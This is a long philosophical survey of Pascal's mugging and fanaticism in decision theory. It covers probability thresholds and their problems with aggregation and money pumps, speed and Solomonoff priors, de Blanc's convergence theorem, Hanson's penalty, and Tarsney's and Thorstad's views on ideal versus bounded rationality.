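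Tying the threshold to reliability also means, oddly, that a group should consider probabilities its members should ignore. Razdan points out that a group of independent agents is much less likely to fail than one agent, so it can safely consider smaller probabilities. If three machines each have a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of failure, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Each machine alone would ignore a 10⁻¹² chance that the stranger's promise is true, but together they would have to count it, and they would pay. For people, the threshold is too high, since someone with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of badly misunderstanding a situation would have to ignore every danger less likely than that.

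Razdan responds to the charge of ignoring grave dangers that most catastrophes are much more probable than the failure of a well-built system. For the rest, he says, engineers can carry out separate safety studies with different thresholds. This may be good engineering, but something other than the threshold then has to determine which tiny risks to study. He also recommends capping utility where possible. An agent with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ may need a cap, because a swindler could still exploit it with a slightly better story, one to which the agent assigns a probability of one in a billion.

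### Dividing up the outcomes

The simple two-step rule has a technical flaw, which Martin Smith shows with an example about asbestos. A man wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses of this kind has asbestos in its walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both are equally harmful. If the rule ignores probabilities below one in 15,000, he should take the risk of asbestos into account. But if he lists blue and brown asbestos as separate outcomes, each has a probability of one in 20,000, so the rule lets him ignore both and drill.

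Dividing outcomes more finely can push all of them below the threshold. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large N and pays that many dollars. If N is 9,998, there are 10,000 equally likely results, and the average prize is almost $5,000. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a thousand would ignore every result and have nothing left to calculate with.

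Kosonen discusses a version called tail discounting that avoids both problems. The agent ranks the outcomes by value and trims the best and worst until their combined probability reaches the threshold. He then treats each trimmed outcome as equal in value to the nearest one that remains. The two kinds of asbestos are equally bad and together have a probability of one in 10,000, so the agent counts them whether he lists them as one outcome or two. In Pruss's game he trims a few results at each end, and the expected prize hardly changes. He still trims the stranger's reward. So this objection defeats the simple rule but not every kind of threshold.

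### Risks that add up

Ranking the outcomes of one decision doesn't help when the danger comes from many decisions. If someone takes a 10⁻⁷ risk of death ten million times, the chance that it kills him is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

With a threshold of one in a million, he would ignore the risk every time. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests the natural reply that people wear seat belts to reduce their overall risk. On this view, we should apply the threshold to the total risk from all our journeys, not to each journey.

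Yoaav Isaacs (2016) raised a similar objection to Nicholas Smith's principle, arguing that it must allow people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards unless they give up dominance reasoning. (One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case.) A wheel with ten million slots illustrates the general idea. For each slot, you can accept a millionth of a unit on the condition that you die if the wheel stops there. Each deal has a 10⁻⁷ chance of killing you, so you ignore that chance and accept. If you accept all the deals, you gain 10 units and are certain to die.

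Smith replied that he doubted his principle had this implication, since that depends on whether decision theory should allow infinitely many decisions at once. He added that the implication would not be a problem anyway. A defender can also point out that Smith's ε varies. If you treat the ten million deals as one decision, death has a probability of 1, and no reasonable ε would exclude it. But this defence requires knowing which decisions to group together.

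Sometimes the small probabilities are spread across different people's actions. Rethink Priorities reports a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell, which Kosonen also discusses, in which a billion people could each fire a missile at an asteroid. Each missile has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting. If everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody fires, although together they would have a 63 percent chance of saving the world. Kosonen considers the reply that people in this position should look at the probability that their combined actions will succeed.

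As she notes, this reply treats the asteroid differently from Pascal's mugger. The mugger either has magical powers or doesn't, so the chance that anyone gets the reward stays tiny however many people pay him. The reply is less useful against a series of different strangers. If their claims are independent and the passer-by expects to meet more than a thousand of them, the combined probability passes one in a billion. He should then count all their offers and pay every one, by the same method of adding up risks that justifies wearing a seat belt.

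### Bets below the threshold

Treating a probability as zero also affects other decisions. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who excludes a possibility will not take any bet on it, however favourable. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a person who is offered one of two free missile launchers to use against the asteroid. One has a one-in-a-billion chance of success and the other has half that chance. She should obviously take the better one, but if she counts both chances as zero, she has no reason to prefer it. She could use the true probabilities to break the tie, but she would then have to explain why they matter when she picks a launcher and not when she decides whether to fire one.

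Kosonen argues that people who ignore probabilities below a threshold are also open to money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, this person will pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with A again and less money.

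Thresholds allow something similar because a probability can cross the threshold as events unfold. Suppose someone with a threshold of one in a billion owns a ticket for a two-stage draw. He has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the first stage and, if he passes, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of winning 10¹² units.

1. Before the first stage, his overall chance of winning is 10⁻¹¹. He counts it as zero, so the ticket seems worthless to him. A dealer offers to exchange it for one that pays 100 units if he passes the first stage, at a fee of 0.05 units. The new ticket is worth 0.1 units to him, so he accepts.
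2. If he passes the first stage, he collects 100 units. The chance of winning the original prize is now 10⁻⁸, which is above his threshold, so a place in the second stage is worth 10,000 units to him. The dealer sells it to him for 101.

If he fails the first stage, he has lost 0.05 units and gained nothing. If he passes, he has the same chance his original ticket gave him, but has lost 1.05 units.

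He could avoid this by foreseeing the second trade and refusing the first, but then he keeps a ticket he considers worthless instead of one he values. He could also accept the first trade and resolve to keep the 100 units, but once he has passed the first stage, he will think that plan is a mistake. Kosonen examines several such policies and concludes that these money pumps are a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities. Someone with unbounded utility can also lose money needlessly by trading St. Petersburg tickets.

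### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Against the de minimis principle* (2020) that a theory of how we should decide should not include a threshold below which risks are ignored. Risk managers call such risks *de minimis*. Lundgren and Stefánsson find a problem with applying a threshold locally, to one risk at a time, and with applying it globally, to all the relevant risks together.

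If people treat very small probabilities as zero locally, considering each risk separately, they may ignore risks that matter. Suppose a new paint will kill exactly one of the ten million people who use it, and nobody can tell which one. Each user's risk is one in ten million. A regulator who ignores risks below one in a million can dismiss the risk to each user and approve a paint that is certain to kill someone.

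If the regulator applies the threshold globally, he first adds up the risks and finds that a death is certain, so he has to count it. But ordinary people don't have the information or the computing power to do this for their own decisions. A driver would have to estimate how many journeys she will ever make, how dangerous each will be, and how much her other activities add to the total. If she knew all that, she could put the small risks into an expected utility calculation, and a threshold would save her very little work.

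This is a serious problem for anyone who defends thresholds by pointing to human limits. The local rule is simple enough for people to follow but overlooks certain deaths. The global rule avoids that mistake but is too demanding for them. A practical person could compromise, for example by adding up the risks of a year's driving and ignoring all other risks. That would often work well, but someone has to decide which risks to group together, and a sensible choice will depend on how much harm those risks could do.

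Lundgren and Stefánsson also describe a risk analyst who has to rank paints for a playground by their danger to health. If one paint is worse than another only in circumstances less likely than the threshold, the analyst must rank them as equally good, even though the second paint is never worse and might be better. The analyst could use dominance to break the tie, but if the safer paint cost a penny more, it would no longer dominate.

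### Negligible because abnormal

Martin Smith accepts that some risks are negligible but does not measure risk by probability. On his account, the risk of an outcome is low if the outcome would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes much longer, there must be some reason, such as a breakdown or a diversion. If your opponent at poker is dealt a better hand than your three of a kind, you are unlucky, but there is nothing special to explain.

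Smith developed the account partly because of a case that thresholds handle badly. An organiser draws a ticket from a barrel and has an innocent person killed if it is the marked one. With enough tickets, the probability of death falls below any threshold. Smith thinks nobody could ignore this risk, though many people would ignore the greater chance of killing someone on a short drive to buy a friend some painkillers. A fatal accident on the drive would need an explanation, such as brake failure, whereas the marked ticket could come up as easily as any other.

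He ranks outcomes by abnormality, with 0 for the most normal, then 1, 2 and so on. The rank of "X or Y" is the lower of the two ranks, because explaining either one is enough to explain "X or Y". The agent leaves out every outcome above a chosen rank, then calculates expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of those that remain. This solves the asbestos problem, because if asbestos of some kind is normal enough to count, at least one of the two kinds must be as well. Dividing the danger into kinds therefore can't remove all of it from the calculation.

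A benefactor with vast hidden powers would need a lot of explaining, so the passer-by may ignore him. But suppose the stranger is selling tickets in a fair lottery with a trillion tickets and a real prize of 10¹⁵ units. No winning ticket would need a special explanation, so the passer-by has to count the prize, and buying a ticket for 5 units has an expected net gain of 995. Many people will welcome this distinction between wild promises and genuine long shots. But it does not prevent fanaticism about fair lotteries, since the organiser can always print more tickets and offer a larger prize.

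Smith also admits that his account has trouble with dangers that accumulate. If a damaged roof rests on twenty supports, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, and will collapse if any of them fails, the chance of a collapse is about 18 percent. The failure of any one support would be abnormal, and a collapse would be no more abnormal, so on his account someone who ignores the first risk may also ignore the second and move in. A stricter limit on abnormality would avoid this, but Smith concedes that it would look ad hoc without an independent reason, and he leaves the problem open.

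It is also hard to say how abnormal God's existence would be. Believers often hold that God explains everything else and needs no explanation, while an atheist may think the opposite. Even if an unbeliever may ignore the possibility that God exists, Smith doesn't say that he must. He leaves open whether maximising ordinary expected utility is also rational. If it is, the passer-by may walk on but would do nothing wrong by paying. Smith presents his account as part of a theory of ideal decision-making, not as a way to save time or memory, so an agent with unlimited amounts of both could ignore the stranger for the same reason.

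## Giving less credence to hypotheses that need more computation

Someone who applies a threshold accepts that the stranger's promise has a probability of 10⁻¹² and then ignores the promise. The passer-by could instead argue that 10⁻¹² was too high, because a world in which the stranger can keep his promise might take an enormous amount of computation.

The computation here is what a computer would need to simulate the world a hypothesis describes, not the effort the passer-by spends thinking about it. He can consider a galaxy with a hundred billion inhabited planets in a second, but a computer simulating that galaxy would have to keep track of every planet. Whether someone believes that worlds needing more computation are improbable need not depend on how fast they think. The proposal is a claim about what the world is probably like, so human limits are not evidence for it.

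### Short programs and enormous numbers

The proposal responds to a problem with Ray Solomonoff's prior, a well-known formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The prior gives a string of data the probability that a universal computer would print something starting with that string if coin tosses supplied its program (Filan, Hutter and Leike, *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, 2016). A particular program of L binary digits (bits) comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the program's contribution to the total.

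But a short program can produce an enormous number. Yudkowsky's 2007 post illustrates this with a notation in which 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power 3³, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 means a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers tall. A simple program can compute 3↑↑↑3, although writing out its digits would take far more material than the known universe contains.

Under Solomonoff's prior, credence falls too slowly as the promised reward grows to protect Pascal from Bostrom's mugger. A probability of 10⁻¹² corresponds to a description of about 40 bits. If the stranger promises 3↑↑↑3 units instead of 10¹⁵, and this takes 20 more bits to describe, the probability falls by a factor of about a million, to 10⁻¹⁸, but the reward grows by a factor too large to write out in digits.

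### De Blanc's theorem

The trouble would arise even if no stranger ever promised anything. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds inputs to an unknown environment and gets a whole number back each time. The agent has tried finitely many inputs so far. He makes three assumptions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations.
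2. Some computable function provides a positive lower limit for these probabilities.
3. The agent's utility for the results is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of any untried input is then undefined, because the sum of probability times utility never converges.

To prove this, de Blanc lists all programs in order and lets B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns for the new input. B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often. From the program that returns B(n), he builds a hypothesis that matches all the agent's observations and gives the new input a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value. The lower limit on the hypothesis's probability is computable, and so is its reciprocal, so B(n) exceeds that reciprocal infinitely often. Each time, probability times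 utility is at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum of these products can't converge.

It follows that a computable utility function always has convergent expectations only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. De Blanc admits that it is questionable to assume utility depends only on what the agent perceives, since people care about their families themselves and not about perceiving them. He thinks bounding utility may be the simplest solution, but he also suggests considering fewer hypotheses. According to LessWrong's page on Pascal's mugging, people sometimes misread his 2007 paper as proof that unbounded utility is inconsistent. The theorem depends on the prior, so someone who wants to keep unbounded utility can try changing the prior.

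### Penalising running time

In his post, Yudkowsky considers penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. He calls this "a hack that solves the problem", but asks, "is it true?"

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, had already proposed a prior of this kind while studying which possible universes are most likely. He postulated that everything too slow to compute within time t should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. One way to draw from his "speed prior" is to toss a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes i tosses, let a random program run for up to 2ⁱ steps. Each bit the program reads halves this limit.

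Filan and colleagues define a simpler variant, in which a program of L bits that runs for t steps has weight

2⁻ᴸ / t.

Suppose that a world with n happy people takes at least n steps to compute. Its weight is then at most 2⁻ᴸ/n, so its weight times n is at most 2⁻ᴸ, however large n is. If each unit of reward also takes at least one step and 2⁻ᴸ is 10⁻¹², the stranger's offer is worth at most a trillionth of a unit, even if he promises 3↑↑↑3 units. The prior also violates de Blanc's second assumption. Short programs can run for longer than any computable function of their length, so the probabilities have no computable lower limit.

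This penalty works only if larger payoffs take proportionately more computation. Printing the number 10ⁿ takes only about n steps, so the payoffs of someone who cared about the number on a screen would still grow faster than the penalty, as would those of a person whose happiness could grow without further computation. *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?*, a post on LessWrong, similarly distinguishes the complexity of a number n from that of a world containing n things. It argues that the second is proportional to n, because a program needs that much memory to keep track of everything. But a short program can use a lot of memory, so this is a reason to penalise memory use, not evidence that large worlds need long descriptions.

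Even if the penalty limits the value of each offer, the total over all possible worlds may still be infinite. Schmidhuber notes that his coin-tossing procedure has an infinite expected running time. A limit of 2ⁱ steps has a probability of 2⁻ⁱ, so every i adds 1 to the expected running time, as in a St. Petersburg game. If payoffs are proportional to running time, paying and refusing may both have infinite expected utility. Making the probability of a limit of 2ⁱ steps proportional to 2⁻²ⁱ would avoid this, but the steeper penalty would need its own justification.

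### The cost of an ordinary world

The calculation for the stranger's offer left out the computation needed for an ordinary world, in which he is a fraud. Suppose this world takes T steps, and each promised unit adds one step. The time penalty then multiplies the odds that he is a benefactor by T/(T + R), where R is the reward. The table gives the expected reward before subtracting the price of 5 units, ignoring the few extra bits needed to describe a larger promise.

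| Promised reward | No time penalty | Ordinary world takes 10¹² steps | Ordinary world takes 10³⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 1 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁸⁸ | 1 | 10¹⁸ |

The expected reward levels off at 10⁻¹² × T, which is below the price only if an ordinary world takes fewer than 5 trillion steps. If each unit of reward takes a billion steps, that maximum rises to 5 × 10²¹ steps. A world that follows real physics in detail could easily exceed either figure, since Schmidhuber cites an estimate that a single kilogram of matter can perform up to 10⁵¹ operations per second. So the time penalty justifies walking on only if the ordinary world takes little computation compared with the reward.

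### Is the actual world cheap to compute?

Nothing shows that hypotheses needing more computation are less likely to be true. Yudkowsky asks whether he should conclude that the universe is a rough simulation of his own mind, or that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop", because these would take less computation. If real galaxies take 10²⁰ times as much computation as a backdrop that looks the same from Earth, the speed prior favours the backdrop by that factor. A defender can reply that a convincing fake needs a longer program, and about 66 extra bits would cancel the advantage. But Yudkowsky says that simulating a mind takes exponentially less computation than real quantum physics, so the factor could be far larger than 10²⁰.

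Schmidhuber supports his prior by imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes with limited resources. Such a programmer would use the fastest method and would be less likely to run a search the more computation it needed. The argument relies on the programmer's limits, not the passer-by's, so people who doubt that anyone computes the universe have little reason to accept it.

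Schmidhuber also uses the prior to make predictions. Radioactive decay should follow a short, fast algorithm instead of being truly random. The probability that the universe will last 2ⁿ times as long as it already has should be at most 2⁻ⁿ, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. He acknowledges that these predictions go against mainstream physics, and suggests that nobody has found a pattern in decay because nobody has looked systematically.

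The speed prior has a better justification as a tool for prediction. Filan and colleagues show that when a fast deterministic program generates a sequence, the number of errors made by a predictor using their version of the prior grows only as the logarithm of the sequence's length. This is a good reason to use the prior if the source of the data takes little computation to simulate, but it doesn't show that the universe is such a source. Their prior is also impractical for limited agents, since computing it takes doubly exponential time.

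### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty that doesn't depend on computation. As LessWrong's page explains, it applies to hypotheses in which you are in a unique position to affect a vast number of people who can't affect you in the same way. If one person decides the fate of n others, only one in n + 1 people in that world makes that decision. The penalty therefore divides the probability that you are that person by about n. If the stranger promises to save n lives and his story would otherwise have a probability of 10⁻¹², paying him saves at most a trillionth of a life in expectation.

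Hanson's penalty gives no reason to doubt that the galaxies exist, because it doesn't make a large universe less likely unless you have special power over it. But it covers fewer cases than the speed prior. Bostrom's mugger offered Pascal extra happy days of his own, and the stranger's 10¹⁵ units might also go to the passer-by alone. Neither offer gives anyone power over many other people, so the penalty doesn't apply. It also doesn't affect a heaven open to everyone, since everyone in that world can make the same wager.

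A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed adjusting utilities instead of probabilities, by giving people less weight the more information it takes to describe their universe and locate them in it. Picking out one person among 10¹⁵ takes about 50 bits, so each would count about 10⁻¹⁵ as much, and the total would stop growing with the number of people. Another commenter objected that creating one more very happy person might then make things worse, by reducing the weight of a hundred people who were even happier.

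### Strong evidence for a large effect

Both penalties make it harder for evidence to show that an action would have a huge effect. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines a man in the street who offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5. Someone who thinks the probability that the offer is real is below one in a googolplex should apparently still be sure it is bogus after the man snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear.

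*Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* replies that the evidence only has to be as improbable as the claim. If you saw a machine pick 7 at random from an immense range of whole numbers, you would believe it had, however unlikely that was. A commenter answers that you should be quicker to suspect an error in your senses, because random noise could produce any experience with a far higher probability.

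The commenter is right about a googolplex. Noise produces any particular million-bit experience with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰, so the experience can't make a hypothesis more than 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ times as likely relative to noise. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits. But for the stranger's original promise, 50 bits of evidence, equivalent to correctly predicting 50 coin tosses, would offset a penalty of 10¹⁵.

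Evidence can also bring the Wager back while the promise is still very unlikely to be true. Suppose the passer-by gives a promise of R units a probability of 10⁻¹²/R, then sees evidence that is 10 trillion times more likely if the stranger is genuine than if he isn't. The offer now has an expected value of about 10 units, so the passer-by should pay 5. If R is 10¹⁰⁰, he should pay even though he thinks the chance of a reward is only about 10⁻⁹⁹. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but accepts that penalising large utilities in the prior doesn't completely eliminate recklessness.

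### An infinite heaven

If probability falls in proportion to running time, a future that never ends has a probability of zero. Schmidhuber writes, "Infinite futures have measure zero." An unbeliever who adopts his prior can therefore reject Pascal's table at the first step, because p is no longer positive.

But this result comes from how Schmidhuber constructed the prior, not from evidence about heaven. It also conflicts with regularity. Believers are unlikely to grant that heaven is a computation at all, let alone one that somebody with limited resources has to run. *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* points out that even on the computational view, an endless loop is one of the easiest things to program. The writer is drawn to giving infinite cases zero probability but isn't convinced this is correct.

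### Doubt about the right prior

The passer-by might also be unsure which prior to use. Suppose he is 99 percent confident in a prior that penalises running time and 1 percent confident in Solomonoff's, which gives the stranger's promise a probability of about 10⁻¹² however large the reward. Averaging the two priors, weighted by his confidence in each, gives the promise a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁴. A reward of 10¹⁵ units then makes the offer worth at least 10 units, twice its price. If he gives Solomonoff's prior only one chance in a billion, the offer is still worth more than its price for any reward above 5 × 10²¹ units.

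A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* calls this the standard counterargument. The post's writer objects that someone who reserves some probability for being wrong about every possible scenario can't make the probabilities add up to 1. That is true if he adds a fixed amount to each of infinitely many scenarios, but the passer-by is averaging two complete priors, and the average is also a prior. The promise would regain its force unless he gave Solomonoff's prior no credence at all, and the argument from a Great Programmer with limited computing resources is much too weak to justify that.

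## Whether a standard for limited agents answers the original question

Pascal asked which bet is better, and a critic can say that much of the reply from limited agents answers a different question. Saying that people have little time, small memories and a poor grasp of tiny probabilities only describes the person placing the bet. A passer-by's inability to keep track of a one-in-a-trillion chance doesn't show that the chance is worth less than 5 units, just as a kitchen scale's failure to register a feather doesn't show that the feather weighs nothing.

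### Fanaticism as a claim about ideal reasoners

Wilkinson defined fanaticism as a claim about which prospects are better. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) turns it into a claim about what rationality requires people to prefer. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) specifies that he means the ideal standard, which is what rationality would require of an agent without cognitive limits. He thinks people should "in some sense aim to approximate" this standard. If fanaticism is a claim about ideal agents, no fact about human memory or attention can refute it directly.

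Tarsney nevertheless rejects fanaticism, for a reason unrelated to human limits. A fanatic prefers a St. Petersburg game to any payoff it could produce, and so can end up with a worse game than one that was available.

He also rejects the most general form of the opposite view, that some sure benefit always outweighs a small enough shift in probability, whatever is at stake. To put numbers on his argument, suppose someone would always take 1 unit for certain over a one-in-a-million shift in the chance of anything. She owns a wheel with a million equally likely slots, each paying a million units. A dealer offers to add 1 unit to every slot and take a million units off slot 1. By her rule this is an improvement, because the sure unit outweighs a one-in-a-million chance of any loss. The dealer then makes the same offer for each of the other slots in turn. After a million trades, each an improvement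 by her rule, every slot has gained a million units and lost a million, so she has the wheel she started with.

Tarsney takes a middle view, that rationality permits a range of attitudes. An ideal agent may maximise the expected value of any bounded utility function that ranks better outcomes higher, or leave some preferences unsettled. An agent whose utility levels off at a million units will refuse the stranger, while one whose utility keeps rising steadily up to 10³⁰ units will pay him. Neither is irrational, so the passer-by may be free to walk on even by the ideal standard, but a being with unlimited powers would have the same freedom.

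Tarsney restricts the argument to finite outcomes and lists eternal salvation among the topics he has no space to discuss. His conclusion therefore applies to the stranger and to Bostrom's mugger, but not to Pascal's original table.

### When the money would help other people

The ideal standard may be less permissive if the 5 units would otherwise go to charity. Tarsney's argument for this uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Nearly everyone accepts that a rational agent should prefer the dominant option.

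Suppose the value of the world is the sum of the value of everyone's life. We are very uncertain about that total, since we know little about how well the lives of past people and animals went. Saving 5 lives for certain would slightly raise the chance that the total reaches any given level, but by less the more uncertain we are. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving an enormous number would raise that chance by up to one in a trillion. If we are uncertain enough, the long shot raises it by more than saving the 5 does, at every level.

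Under some further assumptions about the shape of this uncertainty, Tarsney finds that the long shot dominates when its probability is greater than roughly

lives saved for certain / spread of the background uncertainty,

where the spread is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the value that our choice can't affect. With 5 lives and a probability of 10⁻¹², the spread has to exceed 5 trillion lives. Tarsney puts it at billions of lives even if only humans count, and higher if other animals do. A spread of 5 billion would require a donor to prefer long shots with a probability above one in a billion, but would leave her free to turn the stranger down.

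This argument is unlikely to affect a passer-by thinking only about himself, because his uncertainty about the rest of his own life doesn't reach trillions of units. But a donor's permission to refuse may depend on how much she knows about the rest of the world.

### Would a faster thinker pay?

We can test whether a refusal rests on the agent's limits by imagining the agent without them. If the passer-by would pay when given as much computing power as he likes, with the same evidence and values, then he was refusing because of what he couldn't do, not because he judged paying to be worse.

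| Why he refuses | What he does with unlimited computing power |
|---|---|
| He has one habit for all strangers because he can't tell their offers apart | Pays |
| The promise didn't come up in a million imagined worlds | Pays |
| His model was too small to include the promise | Pays, if he then gives it a probability of 10⁻¹² |
| He ignores anything less likely than a fault in his own reasoning | Pays, once checking makes such faults rarer than 10⁻¹² |
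| Utility has a ceiling of a million units | Refuses |
| Word has spread that he pays, so most strangers are now frauds | Refuses |

More computing power might also change his probability, by revealing that the stranger's story contradicts itself or that benefactors of this kind are far rarer than he supposed. But his present probability should already allow for these possibilities. Suppose he thinks there is a 99.9 percent chance that a full analysis would lower the probability to 10⁻⁴⁰, and a 0.1 percent chance that it would raise it to 10⁻⁹. The weighted average is 10⁻¹², which is where he started. If he expects the analysis to lower his probability on average, he should lower it now.

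A refusal can fail this test without being foolish. A driver in a strange town may stick to the main road because she can't read a map of the side streets while driving. With a better memory she would take a short cut. Given the memory she has, she is right to stay on the main road, but she would be wrong to conclude that it is shorter.

### "Ought" implies "can"

Defenders of the bounded standard can answer that Pascal was advising human beings. He told his readers that they must wager, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Thorstad likewise says that rationality can't require people to use decision methods beyond their abilities, such as some full calculations of expected utility. If no human being can survey every hypothesis, a standard that requires it doesn't apply to human beings. On this view, a person who decides well with the abilities he has meets the only standard that applies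 to him, so it is a mistake to call his decision second best.

This is a good reply to anyone who criticises the passer-by for failing to calculate something he couldn't calculate. But it excuses him only from methods he can't carry out, and he can both multiply 10⁻¹² by 10¹⁵ and hand the stranger 5 units.

The defence is stronger when people can perform the best act but have no way of telling which act it is. Anyone can press the 40 digits that open the safe in Halpern and Pass's example, but it would be odd to tell someone who doesn't know the combination that she ought to have pressed them. It would be just as odd to tell her that she ought to have touched a certain lamp post because the imaginary being would reward whoever touched it next, if nobody had ever thought of him. But the stranger has told the passer-by what to do and what it will bring, so the passer-by doesn't have this excuse.

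An unbeliever has a better claim to be unable to do what Pascal wants, since few people can believe something just by deciding to. But Pascal asks him only to take steps towards belief, such as attending mass, and he can do that.

### Judging the decision by how he made it

Another defence appeals to how the passer-by decides. In a definition Thorstad quotes, Simon wrote in 1976 that "Behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Simon contrasted this with substantive rationality, which concerns the act itself. If the passer-by gives the stranger a sensible amount of thought and walks on, his refusal is procedurally rational. Simon's followers would usually add that this is the kind of rationality that matters for limited agents.

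Thorstad agrees that the process matters but denies that a good process makes the resulting act rational. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They may have been right not to check. Checking every quick answer would waste much effort, so any sensible policy allows a few mistakes. But the answer is still a mistake, and betting on it would be a bad idea.

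Thorstad makes the same point about choices. Suppose a traveller wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She takes the first room that meets these conditions, so she passes up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and books a barely adequate one for nearly $150. The economist Frank Knight wrote of cases where thinking isn't worth the effort that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad finds this paradoxical and avoids it by assessing the method and the booking separately. Her method was rational because it saved effort, but her booking was irrational because a better room was available. The effort she saved doesn't affect which room is better.

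Thorstad calls this the way of level separation. He applies the same demanding test at every level, so an act or a way of deciding is rational only if no alternative to it is better. The cost of thinking counts when we compare ways of deciding, but not when we compare acts.

By this standard, the passer-by's habit of refusing everyone may be rational if most requests come from ordinary swindlers and he can't easily tell them from the stranger. But if he maximises expected utility and his utility has no ceiling, refusing this particular stranger is still irrational, because it gives up 995 units. Thorstad doesn't discuss the stranger or the Wager, but on his view a good habit of refusing would not make this refusal the right act.

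Someone might object that this gives the passer-by no advice on a choice he has to make. But if he has only his habit to go on, he will follow it. Once he has done the multiplication, he no longer has a reason to rely on the habit, just as the traveller has no reason to keep her booking after she notices the better room. He might still worry that giving in once would weaken his resistance. If it led him to pay 5 units each to 200 more swindlers who gave him nothing back, he would lose 1,000 units and should refuse, unless the stranger raised his offer enough to outweigh that loss.

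The traveller would probably change her booking if she were shown the better room, but most people who saw the passer-by's calculation would still walk on. This suggests that their refusal isn't a mistake caused by taking a short cut. More likely, they doubt the probability, don't think that 10¹⁵ units can be worth so much, or reject expected utility as a guide to such bets. People with better memories could object to the bet for the same reasons.

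### A habit that keeps swindlers away

A way of deciding can also be useful because of its effect on others. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. If the man could make himself temporarily insane, threats would not work on him and he could not note the robber's licence plate, so the robber would have less reason to hurt anyone. It would be rational for the man to make himself insane, but what he did while insane would still be irrational.

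The passer-by might have a similar reason to become a person who never pays strangers, since swindlers who knew this would leave him alone. But if the stranger has never heard of him and nobody will find out what he does, refusing doesn't help his reputation. So the advantage of being known as someone who refuses doesn't show that each refusal is the better choice.

### Ignoring effects nobody can foresee

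Thorstad and Mogensen focus on ordinary decisions that could affect the distant future. Someone who gets up early might write a book that people still read in a thousand years, or influence a student who later governs a country. If humanity has a long future, effects like these could matter far more than an extra hour of sleep. But we are usually clueless about them, meaning that we don't know whether an act will make the distant future better or worse, or by how much. People then seem unable to make such decisions rationally, or able to do so only after years of research.

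Thorstad and Mogensen think that treating small probabilities as zero would not help. They point out that a sensible threshold can't be as high as one in a thousand, that nobody knows exactly where it should lie, and that nobody can tell whether the probabilities of the effects of getting up early would be above or below it.

Their own solution is to ask how people should decide instead of which act is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should compare many causes and model their long-run effects in detail. Someone with $500 should hand the decision to a better-informed organisation if possible, or else make a rougher comparison. Someone deciding whether to get up should choose quickly and consider only the next few hours or days.

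One reason is that a better decision may not repay the effort. A more surprising one is that extra information can make a forecast worse. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the forecasts miss on average, and variance is how much they would change if we fitted the same model to different data. Suppose that getting up early improves the distant future by 2 units on average. Ignoring the distant future amounts to always forecasting zero, which has a bias of 2 and no variance, and so adds 4 to the expected squared error. A detailed model might be correct on average but give estimates with a standard deviation of 50 units, which adds 2,500. Of these two methods, ignoring the distant future gives the more accurate forecast.

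The same grounds do not clearly justify ignoring the stranger's promise, because the passer-by would make the same decision at any estimate of its probability above 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. His estimate is certainly unreliable, and a forecast of zero might well have a smaller squared error, but errors in a forecast lead to bad choices only when they push it past the point where the choice changes.

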